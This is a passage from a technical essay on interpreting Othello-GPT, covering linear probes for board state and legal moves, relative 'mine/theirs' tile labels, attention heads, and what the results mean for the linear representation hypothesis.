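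The neurons lined up even better with the output directions of the same tiles, with cosine similarities of around 0.8 to 0.9, so they were raising or lowering the scores of moves. Nanda had trained his probe late in the network, where the activations already contain the move scores. A high score for a tile implies that the tile is empty, so the probe had probably learned to use the score to predict emptiness. He also considers that the network may have learned to align the two directions, since an empty tile is more likely to be legal. In either case, a late probe for "empty" partly detects whether a move on the tile is legal. An edit that adds the empty direction may therefore raise the score of a move on that tile directly, as well as changing the network's representation of the board.

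### Board first or moves first

If Othello-GPT computed the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this for each position. They looked for the earliest layer at which the linear probes label all 64 tiles correctly. They also applied the output map after each layer and looked for the earliest one at which the top $N$ moves are exactly the legal ones, where $N$ is the number of legal moves.

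In the opening, the board and the moves sometimes become correct at the same layer, often the first. There are few possible openings, so the network may have memorised them. After that, the board usually becomes correct first, as expected. From about move 30, the moves are sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game.

The test may be too strict, because a single wrong label among the 64 tiles counts as a failure, even if that tile has no bearing on any legal move. A probe that is right on 99.6% of tiles would get the whole board right only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions, one requiring only 90% of the tiles to be correct and the other requiring only the tiles that make each legal move playable. In late positions, the legal moves still appeared before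 the board did.

The comparison is also biased against the moves, because the board probes are fitted to each layer separately while the output map is fitted only to the last one. The moves still come first, which makes the result more convincing.

However, the test for moves gets easier as the board fills up. If a layer detects only which tiles are empty and ranks those tiles at random, its chance of putting the legal ones on top is about 1 in 30 million when 10 of 30 empty tiles are legal, but 1 in 10 when three of five are. The finding could therefore be explained by simple cues that often suffice when few tiles are left, without a second full method for finding legal moves.

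Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that, late in the game, the network may combine whether a tile is empty with simple features, such as whether it lies on the border or has the player's own discs around it. They rule out that the network stops using the board then, because edits to the board still change its predictions after move 30. They leave open how the network uses the board and these features together. It may have several separate circuits, or its early layers may make a rough guess that later layers refine with the board. The steady decline of illegal top moves from layer to layer favours refinement, but a network with several circuits could produce the same curve.

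### Detecting an illegal move after it has been played

Cao, Hindupur and Ba approached legality from the other side. They asked whether the activations reveal that the move just played was against the rules. They distinguish three kinds of violation:

- The move lands on an occupied tile.
- The move lands on an empty tile but encloses no opposing disc.
- The move would be legal for the opponent but not for the player whose turn it is.

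The last kind is strictly a special case of the one before it, and the probes treat it separately.

They took positions from 800 games and, for each kind of violation, replaced the move played with an illegal one drawn at random from all the candidates. The versions of a game differ only in that move, so a probe can't succeed by recognising unusual openings or the stage of the game. They trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer, at the replaced move's token, and no game appeared in both the training and test sets.

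The probe that separates legal from illegal moves was 89.0% accurate, against 50% for guessing. Its AUROC was 0.942. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen illegal move a higher illegality score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe with four labels, legal and the three kinds of violation, was 77.6% accurate, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves onto occupied tiles, with an F1 score of 0.64.

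The legality probe most often misses violations of the simplest rule, that a disc must be placed on an empty tile. This is strange because the first layer already separates empty from occupied tiles. The flipped feature may explain it. A legal move always flips at least one disc, and a move that encloses nothing flips none. If a weighted sum can read the flip on each tile, another can add up the flips across the board, and a total near zero indicates an illegal move. But a disc placed on an occupied tile may still enclose a run of opposing discs, so this signal would miss such violations. Comparing the direction of the legality probe with the sum of the 64 flipped directions would test this explanation.

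The linear trace that illegal moves leave is more likely a by-product of computing the board than the output of a rule-checker that the network uses to choose moves. Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so detecting one would not have improved its predictions. The probe also classifies a move that has already been played, whereas the output scores concern possible next moves.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples of them. They measured the distance between the activation vectors at consecutive positions and compared it with the usual distance at that move number in legal games. The distance tends to be smaller than usual after an illegal move. Using a window of four moves on either side, this measure reached an AUROC of about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that enclose nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied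 tiles. Recomputing the distance on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active features, raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight autoencoder types. Both overall scores are well below the supervised probe's, and at the threshold chosen for the raw activations, 37% of legal moves were flagged as illegal.

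## Why a model that plays both sides would label tiles by the player to move

If every disc in Othello changes colour and the turn goes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Othello-GPT predicts Black's and White's moves with the same weights, so by labelling tiles "mine" and "theirs" it can use what it learns about one player's moves for the other's. Nanda and colleagues say in a footnote that, in hindsight, this symmetry clearly makes relative labels perfectly "sensible" for the model. Nanda found the labels through a neuron, and the symmetry argument came afterwards.

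### Colour adds nothing to relative labels

Let $B$ be the board as a list of 64 numbers, with $+1$ for a black disc, $-1$ for a white disc and $0$ for an empty tile. As before, $p = +1$ if Black is to move and $p = -1$ if White is. Write $L(B, p)$ for the set of legal tiles. Swapping all colours and the turn leaves this set unchanged:

$$L(-B, -p) = L(B, p).$$

If White is to move, this gives $L(B, -1) = L(-B, +1)$. If Black is to move, nothing needs to change. Both cases fit one formula:

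$$L(B, p) = L(pB, +1).$$

The product $pB$ is the relative board, with $+1$ for mine, $-1$ for theirs and $0$ for empty. The legal moves depend on this board alone, and so does the best possible prediction of a randomly chosen legal move. If $F(B, p, a)$ is the board after a move on tile $a$, then $F(-B, -p, a) = -F(B, p, a)$, so a network can also work out flips without knowing which player is Black.

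This proves that relative labels are sufficient, but absolute labels plus the turn are also sufficient, since they contain the same information. The argument for relative labels has to be that they require less computation.

Any saving must come from patterns smaller than the whole board that occur on both players' turns, such as a single line of capture. A full position and its colour-swapped copy cannot both arise in games without a pass. After $t$ moves without a pass, the board holds $4 + t$ discs, and Black is to move if $t$ is even. Swapping the colours leaves the number of discs unchanged, so the same player would be to move, but the symmetry requires the other player.

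### One line of capture

The tiles that Nanda calls C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal. A move on C0 captures a disc on D1 if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Write $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With relative labels, one neuron can test for the capture:

$$n = \text{ReLU}\big([\text{C0 empty}] + [\text{D1 theirs}] + [\text{E2 mine}] - 2\big)$$

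It outputs 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With absolute labels, the same test takes two neurons, each of which also needs to know the turn:

$$n_B = \text{ReLU}\big([\text{C0 empty}] + [\text{D1 white}] + [\text{E2 black}] + [\text{Black to move}] - 3\big)$$

$$n_W = \text{ReLU}\big([\text{C0 empty}] + [\text{D1 black}] + [\text{E2 white}] + [\text{White to move}] - 3\big)$$

Without the condition on the turn, $n_B$ would also fire on White's turn, when D1 is White's own disc and White cannot capture it.

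A single neuron cannot replace this pair. We can write the turn and the colours of D1 and E2 as three numbers, with $+1$ for Black and $-1$ for White. The neuron would have to fire only for $(1, -1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1)$. These are opposites, so any weighted sum gives them scores $z$ and $-z$, and the neuron can fire for both only if its threshold is below zero. The other six combinations also form pairs of opposites, and at least one member of each pair scores zero or more, so the neuron would also fire for at least three wrong combinations.

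Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. As a rough estimate, one neuron per pattern would require 1,036 neurons with relative labels and 2,072 with absolute labels, slightly more than the 2,048 in one of Othello-GPT's layers. The network has eight such layers, so it has enough neurons for either.

### Neuron 1393 in both frames

Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which led Nanda to the relative labels, behaves like the single detector $n$. The table shows what the relative reading predicts when C0 is empty.

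| Player to move | D1 | E2 | Relative labels of D1 and E2 | Neuron 1393 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | black | theirs, mine | active |
| White | black | white | theirs, mine | active |
| Black | black | white | mine, theirs | inactive |
| White | white | black | mine, theirs | inactive |

Suppose D1 stays white and E2 stays black for several moves. The neuron should then be active on Black's turns and inactive on White's. If the two colours are swapped, it should be active on White's turns instead. Nanda saw this pattern when he plotted the neuron's activity over many games. Within a game it switched on and off from move to move, but whether it was on at odd or even moves varied between games. The absolute detector $n_B$ would be active only on Black's turns in every game.

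The neuron does not match the rule exactly. It strongly raises the score of a move on C0, as expected of a detector for this capture, but it also slightly raises the score of D1, which can't be played if it already holds a disc. When Nanda compared positions with and without the pattern, nearly all the high activations came from positions with it, but some positions with it had negative activations. The pattern seems to be necessary but not sufficient for strong activation, and Nanda did not identify what else the neuron responds to. Its exact function is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that its input is relative, because that evidence rests on the alternation.

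### How the network tells the players' moves apart

The move record does not include the players' colours, but the network receives each move's place in the sequence through a positional embedding, a learned vector added to the token's vector. If no one has passed, Black is to move after an even number of moves and White after an odd number. As a project idea, Nanda suggests subtracting the average positional embedding of the odd positions from that of the even ones to find a direction for "I am playing white", but he gives no measurement.

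Labeling tiles as "mine" or "theirs" hardly requires knowing which player is Black. At position $t$, the player to move made move $i$ exactly when $t - i$ is odd. For example, after Black f5, White f6 and Black d3, White is to move. The difference is 1 for White's own move, f6, and 2 and 0 for Black's moves, f5 and d3. The same rule applies when Black is to move. The color of the player to move matters only for the four starting discs, which no move in the record placed.

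An attention head can apply this rule directly. It weights each earlier position by comparing it with the current one, so it can favour positions where $t - i$ is odd. It then copies information about the tiles that the player to move has played on, so no later step has to convert colours into "mine" and "theirs".

Othello-GPT has such heads. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend only to moves by the player to move, and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to the opponent's. Each of these heads switches between odd and even positions as the game advances, whereas a head that tracked colour would attend to the same player's moves throughout. This suggests that the network uses the relative frame while computing the board, not just in the result. When Nanda first looked at the attention patterns, he noticed that some heads attended only to moves of the same parity as the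 current one, which are the opponent's moves, but he did not see the significance then.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh and colleagues sorted the attention heads of their own eight-layer network by the moves they attend to. The table gives the percentage of each type of head in each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
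| Moves by the player to move | 37.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 87.0 | 62.3 | 49.9 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Moves by the opponent | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 11.5 | 26.5 |
| Other patterns | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 78.3 | 73.4 |

Hazineh and colleagues write that layers 1 to 4 contain only the two alternating types of head, but in their figures this is true only of layers 3 and 4. In the first layer, five of eight heads alternate, the same number that Nanda and colleagues found in Othello-GPT. The categories are rough, and Hazineh and colleagues illustrate them with the heads' behaviour in a sample game, so small differences between layers mean little.

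Alternating heads dominate up to layer 6, and they appeared even in the one-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained. Many of the heads in the last two layers instead attend to the first move of the game or to one of the last two moves. Hazineh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has largely finished computing the board by then. They also found that early heads attend to moves from the whole game and later ones mostly to recent moves.

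These heads could also explain why Baldwin's edit, which added the "black to play" direction after the first layer, gradually swapped mine and theirs on the decoded board. If later heads use that direction to choose which positions to attend to, the edit would make them attend to the other player's moves.

### Why relabelling the board is cheap

Almost every relative label changes with the turn, so a program that stored one board in memory would have to relabel up to 63 discs after each move. This seems wasteful compared with storing colours.

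A transformer computes the boards for all positions in parallel. Each position has its own vector in the residual stream, so the model doesn't have to relabel the earlier board.

The sign matters only when the network copies information about the board from one position to another, which Maar found that it does. For a disc that has not flipped between positions $i$ and $t$,

$$m_t = (-1)^{t-i}\, m_i .$$

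An attention head passes everything it copies through the same fixed matrix, whichever position it comes from. A head that attended equally to positions $t-1$ and $t-2$ would therefore add $m$ and $-m$, which cancel, and lose the label. Alternating heads avoid this. A head that attends to the opponent's moves can copy labels unchanged, because $t - i$ is even, and a head that attends to the moves of the player to move can reverse their sign.

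This may be one reason alternating heads are so common in layers 3 to 6, where there is already a partial board to copy. This is an inference from the architecture, but checking the weights could confirm it. Passing a tile's mine-versus-theirs direction through a head's matrices should preserve its sign for heads of the first kind and reverse it for heads of the second.

Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. They would have to either reverse the label of every disc in that state at each move, or store absolute colours and combine them with the turn when predicting a move. If relative labels depend on the transformer's parallel computation, such a network trained on the same games should be more likely to store black and white in its state. If it used relative labels too, the ease of relabelling in a transformer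 could not be the main reason for them.

### What happens after a forced pass

The training records don't mark passes, so after a pass, whether a position is odd or even no longer determines whose turn it is. Suppose Black moves and White has no legal move, so Black is to move again. The rule that $t - i$ is odd for the mover's own moves is then wrong for every move so far. The rule holds for moves made after the pass, but it stays wrong for all earlier ones until there is another pass.

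Studies of the network handle passes in different ways:

| Study | Treatment of passes |
|---|---|
| Nanda | Removes games with passes |
| Nanda and colleagues | Label discs by odd and even positions |
| *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* | Labels discs by odd and even positions |
| Baldwin | Works out the player to move at each position |
| *From States to Dynamics* | Replays each game to find the player to move, but skips positions with a pass in its tests of flips and legal moves |
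| Chawla and colleagues | Include a skip token in the vocabulary |

If the record contains a skip token for each pass, the turn alternates at every position, so networks trained on such records can't show how Othello-GPT handles unmarked passes.

Othello-GPT probably uses more than odd and even positions to tell whose turn it is, though the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues found that 0.01% of its top moves were illegal, averaged over every step of their validation games. If those games included passes, a network that used only odd and even positions would have chosen moves for the wrong player after each pass, and its error rate should have been higher. Othello-GPT could, for example, also detect that the player who would normally be next has no legal move. But the average alone does not show how well the network does right after a pass.

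No published study seems to report which labels the activations follow after a pass. Once a game has had exactly one pass, the labels based on odd and even positions disagree with the true relative labels about every disc, so the sign of the activation along each tile direction would show which labels the network uses. The network might follow the true player to move at every layer, or it might start with labels based on odd and even positions and correct them in later layers. Attention patterns would help distinguish these cases, since heads that rely only on odd and even positions would attend to the wrong player's moves from before the pass.

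### Chess

In chess, swapping the colours changes the legal moves, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. The symmetry holds only if the board is also mirrored from top to bottom. A pawn of mine on c4 can move to c5 if I am White and to c3 if I am Black, so a detector for pawn moves needs whose turn it is as an input, even with relative labels. Rooks, knights, bishops and queens move the same way for both players, so relative labels would save as much for them as they do in Othello.

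Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games. Each input token was one character of standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The move number before each of White's moves shows whose turn it is, but whether a token's position is odd or even does not, because moves vary in length.

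Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of chess piece. The best was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained networks. He adopted the relative labels from Nanda and colleagues by training one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. This doesn't test whether the network itself uses relative labels, because "mine" and "white" mean the same thing whenever White is to move, so the probes would be equally accurate if the network stored absolute colours.

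The same is true of his edits. He subtracted a direction such as "my pawn on c2" from the activations to remove a piece the network was about to move, then checked whether the next moves were legal without that piece. For the 16-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. This shows that the network uses the direction, but a direction for "white pawn on c2" would have the same effect on White's turn.

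Comparing the two sets of probes would test the frame. If the network labels pieces by the player to move, the direction for "my rook on c4" should be nearly the same on White's turn and on Black's. The pawn directions would be especially informative because relative labels save less for pawns.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and on a chess network. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder receives no labels, so the researcher's choice of "mine" or "white" can't influence the features it finds. Karvonen and colleagues report that interpretable features usually describe the board relative to the player to move, for example "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned".

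They did not measure how many features label tiles relative to the player to move. To avoid complications from the changing turn, they used only activations from just before White's moves, where "mine" always means White and "theirs" always means Black. Their scores for how well the features reconstruct the board therefore cannot show whether the features label tiles by color or by the player to move.

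### Go and the championship games

Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had made the same observation about mine and theirs in Go-playing models. How much this adds depends on those models' input. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so it has to develop the labels itself. Go engines typically receive the board. If the board's format already separates the mover's stones from the opponent's, the relative labels may come from the designers.

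Symmetry can at most explain which labels a network uses once it computes a board. The championship version of Othello-GPT was trained on games with the same symmetric rules, but according to Karvonen, the linear methods that succeeded on the random-game version gave poor results on this one. He suspects that the training set of about 130,000 games was too small. The championship version also predicts illegal moves far more often than the random-game version, so it may never have learned to compute the board reliably.

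### Useful labels or easy labels

The evidence from Othello fits two explanations of why training produced relative labels, and both could be true. The labels may be useful for choosing moves, because one detector per pattern serves both players. They may also be easy to compute, because an attention head can compare odd and even positions without knowing who is Black.

The symmetry between the colours would not be enough to explain this encoding. The rules of Othello also stay the same if the board is rotated or reflected, and a network that exploited this could use far fewer detectors. Yet many of the pattern neurons that Lin and colleagues found are specific to one tile, probably because rotating the board would require moving information between the directions of different tiles, whereas swapping colours only changes a sign. Ease of computation therefore probably matters too, but this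 comparison doesn't show how much.

Three experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Prediction if usefulness decides | Prediction if ease of computation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Black captures only along rows and columns, White only along diagonals | No preference for relative labels | Relative labels |
| Each move token also gives the player's colour | Relative labels | Absolute labels become more likely |
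| Training counts only the predictions of Black's moves | Labels need not change on White's turns | Labels still change with the turn |

In the first experiment, each line of capture belongs to one player, so it needs one detector that includes the turn, whether the labels are relative or absolute. Relative labels therefore no longer reduce the number of detectors, which is the advantage that the symmetry argument depends on. The game would still resemble Othello, and the first three moves of the earlier example (f5, f6 and d3) would remain legal. The variants that Chawla and colleagues used treat both players alike, so they cannot test this. But the group published its game engine and training code, which would make it easier to add a variant with different rules for each player.

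The second experiment keeps the rules the same but uses separate tokens for "Black plays f5" and "White plays f5". Colour is then available from the start, but the model still needs relative labels to use one detector per pattern.

The third experiment tests whether playing both sides matters. The network would still read White's moves, but training would reward it only for predicting Black's. On Black's turns, "mine" always means black, so mine/theirs and black/white labels work equally well. A difference would appear only on White's turns. If black discs kept the same direction on those turns, a single linear probe could read black and white at every position, whereas such a probe fails on Othello-GPT.

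## What the result did for the linear representation hypothesis

Nanda's relabelling turned an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis into early evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on the version of the hypothesis, because researchers use the phrase for several claims, some much stronger than others.

### The hypothesis and its versions

Nanda and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the claim that networks represent features linearly, as directions in activation space. They trace it to work on word vectors that Tomas Mikolov and others published in 2013, which found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give a fuller form, in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature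 vectors:

$$x = \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. In Othello-GPT, one term would be the mine-versus-theirs direction for square d4, with a positive strength when the disc there is mine and a negative one when it is theirs.

The phrase became common only recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found it in 612 papers up to December 2025, all but 16 of them from 2024 and 2025, and they argue that the literature uses it inconsistently. Four versions matter for Othello-GPT:

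- Reading version: a linear map can recover a feature from the activations.
- Editing version: adding a fixed vector to the activations changes a feature, and the network's output changes to match.
- Weak version: some of a network's features are directions.
- Strong version: all the features a network uses are directions.

Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that the reading version is not a definite claim until a researcher fixes the network, the layer, the inputs and the labels, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for errors. For a feature with a few possible labels, such as the state of a tile, their condition is that some $W$ and $b$ exist with

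$$\Pr\big[\arg\max_k\,(Wx + b)_k \neq y\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the probability runs over the chosen inputs. Othello-GPT meets this condition and fails it at the same layer. After layer 7, on random legal games and with a tolerance of 1%, the relative labels pass, since the best probe is wrong on 0.4% of tiles. The absolute labels fail, since a linear probe gets about a quarter of tiles wrong. Whether "the board" is linearly represented therefore has no answer until someone chooses the labels.

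The reading and editing versions are easy to confuse, because a probe's direction and an editing vector are both lists of 512 numbers. Suppose an activation has only two entries and holds two features, $m$ and $g$:

$$x = m\,(1, 0) + g\,(1, 1)$$

Adding the vector $(1, 0)$ to the activation raises $m$ and leaves $g$ unchanged. The probe direction for $m$ is $w = (1, -1)$, because $w \cdot x = m$. Adding $w$ to the activation raises $m$ by 2 but also lowers $g$ by 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general rule that if every activation $x$ changes to $Ax$ for some invertible matrix $A$, an editing vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe direction $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. A vector that works for both probing and editing in one set of coordinates will generally not work for both in another.

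Nanda and colleagues used their probe directions as editing vectors, and the edits worked, which the probes' accuracy did not guarantee. The edits' success suggests that the tile directions overlap little with other features that an edit could have disturbed.

### An apparent counterexample and two predictions

The 2022 result looked like a counterexample because it combined two findings. A linear probe could not read the colours of the discs, and edits made through a nonlinear probe changed the predicted moves. The first finding alone would have been weak evidence, because the network might not have computed the colours at all. The edits showed that the network did represent the board and use it. The strong version of the hypothesis rules out features that a network uses but no linear map can read.

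Nanda expected linear features because a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so the neuron can pick out any combination of linear features in one step. The network would have to decode a nonlinear code before using it. Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear code would "break a lot of my beliefs" about how a network's computation maps onto its activations and weights, and would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks.

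Nanda also says that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg had discussed the question independently of him and disagreed. As Nanda understood it, Olah predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was computing on an underlying linear representation. Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, thought the network had learned a nonlinear one. Wattenberg later co-wrote the paper that reported the linear result.

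Olah's prediction supports the hypothesis more than an explanation found afterwards would, because it could have failed. But Nanda's account of it is second-hand ("I gather") and doesn't quote Olah. As Nanda reports it, Olah predicted that there were underlying linear features but didn't say which, so many different findings could have confirmed it. Nanda calls the result "moderate evidence" that networks in general learn linear representations.

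### Which versions the tile directions support

The relative encoding supports the reading version of the hypothesis for tile labels, and the edits support the editing version. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish between a network forming a linear code and using it, and they cite Nanda and colleagues as an example of evidence for the first. That description is incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues also tested use by adding tile directions to the activations.

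The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is easy to satisfy because it needs only one good example. Othello-GPT, a network of 25 million parameters, provides examples on all 64 tiles of the board.

The result gives the strong version very little support. Nanda and colleagues found linear codes for the board and the flipped tiles, and Baldwin found one for the turn, but these findings can't rule out nonlinear features that nobody has looked for. Othello-GPT was evidence against the strong version before Nanda's result and only consistent with it afterwards.

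Mathematical arguments for linearity do not fill this gap. Lee, Canby and colleagues note that the main theoretical results, which derive linear structure from the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss, apply only to the last layer. In Othello-GPT the last layer must encode the legal moves linearly, as an earlier section showed, but the theory does not require a linear code for the board in the middle layers. Experiments on language models also tend to find the clearest linear features in middle layers, and Lee, Canby and colleagues list why this happens as an open problem.

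### The relabelling objection

A linear probe for black and white failed, Nanda changed the labels to "mine" and "theirs", and the new probe succeeded. The success counted as evidence for the hypothesis, but the earlier failure didn't count against it. If the second set of labels had failed too, a believer in the hypothesis could have tried a third. No number of failures would have forced them to give it up, so the hypothesis is unfalsifiable and therefore not scientific.

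Lee, Canby and colleagues criticize the weak version because its defenders can answer any counterexample with "that wasn't one of the *some* features!" In the comments on the forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author similarly says that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and that this is common.

Some set of labels can always be read linearly from a network's activations, even if the network is untrained. If we pick any direction $d$ in activation space and call a position with activation vector $x$ "blue" when $d \cdot x$ is positive and "green" otherwise, a linear probe can distinguish blue from green perfectly. Linear readability is therefore informative only if something other than the activations restricts the choice of labels.

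Nanda and colleagues give an example of their own, which Wattenberg contributed. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies of mass $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Suppose a network computes this force, and researchers find a neuron whose activation is $r^2$. They could call it a nonlinear representation of distance, since recovering $r$ takes a square root, or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in the formula. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

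The answer even depends on the data. Over distances from 1 to 3, the neuron's value goes from 1 to 4 to 9, and no straight line turns these values back into 1, 2 and 3. Over distances from 10 to 11, the line

$$r \approx \frac{r^2 + 110}{21}$$

is off by at most about 0.012, or a tenth of a percent. A researcher who tested only this narrow range would find that the neuron represents distance linearly. This is why Lee, Canby and colleagues want every claim to come with its inputs and its tolerance.

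The Othello case is in one respect harder to defend than the gravity example, because Nanda had to bring in another variable. Squared distance depends only on distance, but whether a disc is "mine" depends on whose turn it is as well as the disc's colour.

### How far the replies go

Nanda and colleagues don't answer the objection point by point, but their results and the rules of Othello supply three replies.

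One is that the turn is a single bit that repairs the labels of all 64 tiles at once. This can be made quantitative. On an average board, 34 tiles hold discs. Suppose a probe only guessed their colours, and a dishonest researcher could decide separately for every position whether to swap all the labels, choosing whichever version made the probe look better. With $n$ discs, the better of the two versions would be right on a share of about

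$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of them, which is 57% for 34 discs. The linear probe with relative labels gets about 99% of discs right, and Nanda could not choose the bit to suit the probe, because the game determines whose turn it is.

Relabelling the discs from black and white to "mine" and "theirs" adds only one bit of information, whose turn it is. That bit can correct the reading of the whole board only if the activations already encode which discs share a colour. For 34 discs, this pattern takes 33 yes-or-no answers, which must come from the network. The turn supplies only the last answer, which of the two groups is black.

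This reply is convincing for Othello-GPT, and it suggests how to judge other cases. The more freedom a relabelling gives the researcher, the more suspicion it deserves. If the researcher could freely choose one bit for each tile in each position, the same procedure could have produced any result.

The edits are also evidence that the labels were not merely convenient for the probe, since in that case we would not expect the later layers to respond to its directions. They support relative labels over absolute ones, because an "add black" vector and an "add mine" vector do the same thing on Black's turn and opposite things on White's. Nanda and colleagues measured an average of 0.10 errors per case after the edits. If the directions had worked on only one player's turns, and the test cases were split about evenly between the players, the average would have been near 1.4, half the null intervention's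 2.7.

However, gradient descent through the black-and-white probe reached 0.12, so a successful edit alone does not show which labels are right. The difference is that one fixed vector per label was enough for the relative labels.

The relabelling also matches the rules, since the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. Researchers could have worked this out before examining the network, but the published accounts don't show that anyone did. The rules narrow down the sensible labels but don't determine which ones the network uses, since Othello-GPT seems to make little use of another symmetry in the rules, rotation of the board.

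Together, these replies establish the claim about Othello-GPT. They do not answer the general objection, because they show only that this particular relabelling was fair. The hypothesis becomes testable when researchers commit to labels before they train a probe. Nanda's separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns came close to such a test. When the player to move is fixed, "black" and "white" correspond to "mine" and "theirs" in one order or the other, so if both probes had failed, no renaming of the discs could have helped.

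The gravity example also suggests a criterion beyond the researcher's taste, which is the form in which later parts of the network use a feature. A neuron that feeds $r^2$ into a division represents squared distance in that network. In Othello-GPT, neuron 1393 responds to "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" on both players' turns, so it takes relative labels as input. This criterion can still give two answers if different neurons use the same activation in different forms.

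### Features that are not single directions

The evidence against the strong version has since come from other networks. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle.

The days of the week form a circle rather than a line, so no fixed vector can mean "one day later". If adding a vector $v$ to Monday's activation gave Tuesday's, and so on through the week, adding it seven times would lead back to Monday, so $7v = 0$ and $v = 0$. The network needs something like a rotation, which takes two dimensions.

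The circle still satisfies the reading version of the hypothesis. If day $k$ sits at the angle $2\pi k/7$, a probe with seven directions, one pointing at each day, always gives the correct day the highest score. A researcher who trained only this probe would report seven linear features and not notice the circle.

Othello also has a cycle, in which the label of an untouched disc alternates between mine and theirs as the turn passes. No single vector performs this step either, because going from mine to theirs means moving one way along the tile direction, and going back means moving the other way. But a cycle of two steps fits on a line, at +1 and −1, while a cycle of three or more needs a plane. Othello-GPT may be such a clean example of directions partly because Othello has only two players. In a game with three players, the discs would cycle through three relative labels, and a network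 that used such labels might arrange them in a triangle.

Whether the circle refutes the hypothesis depends partly on whether "linear" allows a feature to occupy a subspace of a few dimensions, as Engels and colleagues' features do, or requires a single dimension. Yao and colleagues treat these features as compatible with linearity, as long as the claim is about planes instead of lines. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, by sfeucht, explains that Engels and colleagues exclude features that break down into smaller ones, so that the idea of a multidimensional feature keeps its meaning. The plane that holds a tile's three labels would probably not qualify, because it divides naturally into one direction for whether there is a disc and another for whose it is.

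A 2024 result by Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They studied GRUs, a type of recurrent network. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, these networks encode concepts such as a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion. No flat boundary can separate one complete layer from another, because if the whole outer layer lies on one side, everything inside it does too.

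Wattenberg's argument that squared distance can be represented linearly doesn't apply to the onion, because it relies on a neuron that already holds the square, as in the gravity example. The squared distance from the centre would separate the onion's layers, but it is a sum of squares, which no linear map of the activations can compute.

The onion result refutes the strong version of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it may not carry over to transformers such as Othello-GPT, which rescale the activation vector before each layer uses it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this normalisation as a possible reason for transformers to store features as directions, since rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction.

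Lee, Canby and colleagues collect further cases. The language models GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers as a spiral when adding two-digit numbers. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear code for the relation between pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. This link to frequency comes closest to a rule for when linear codes form, but so far it is only a correlation.

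By 2026, the strong version of the hypothesis looked unlikely to be true, at least for language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer-based ones, but accepts that many features are close to directions over a useful range. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that need different evidence. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose asking whether it holds for one feature, one layer and one network at a time, rather than in general. By that standard, the Othello result is one of the better-specified successes, because its labels, layers and test games are all explicit.

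### Directions as projections of richer structure

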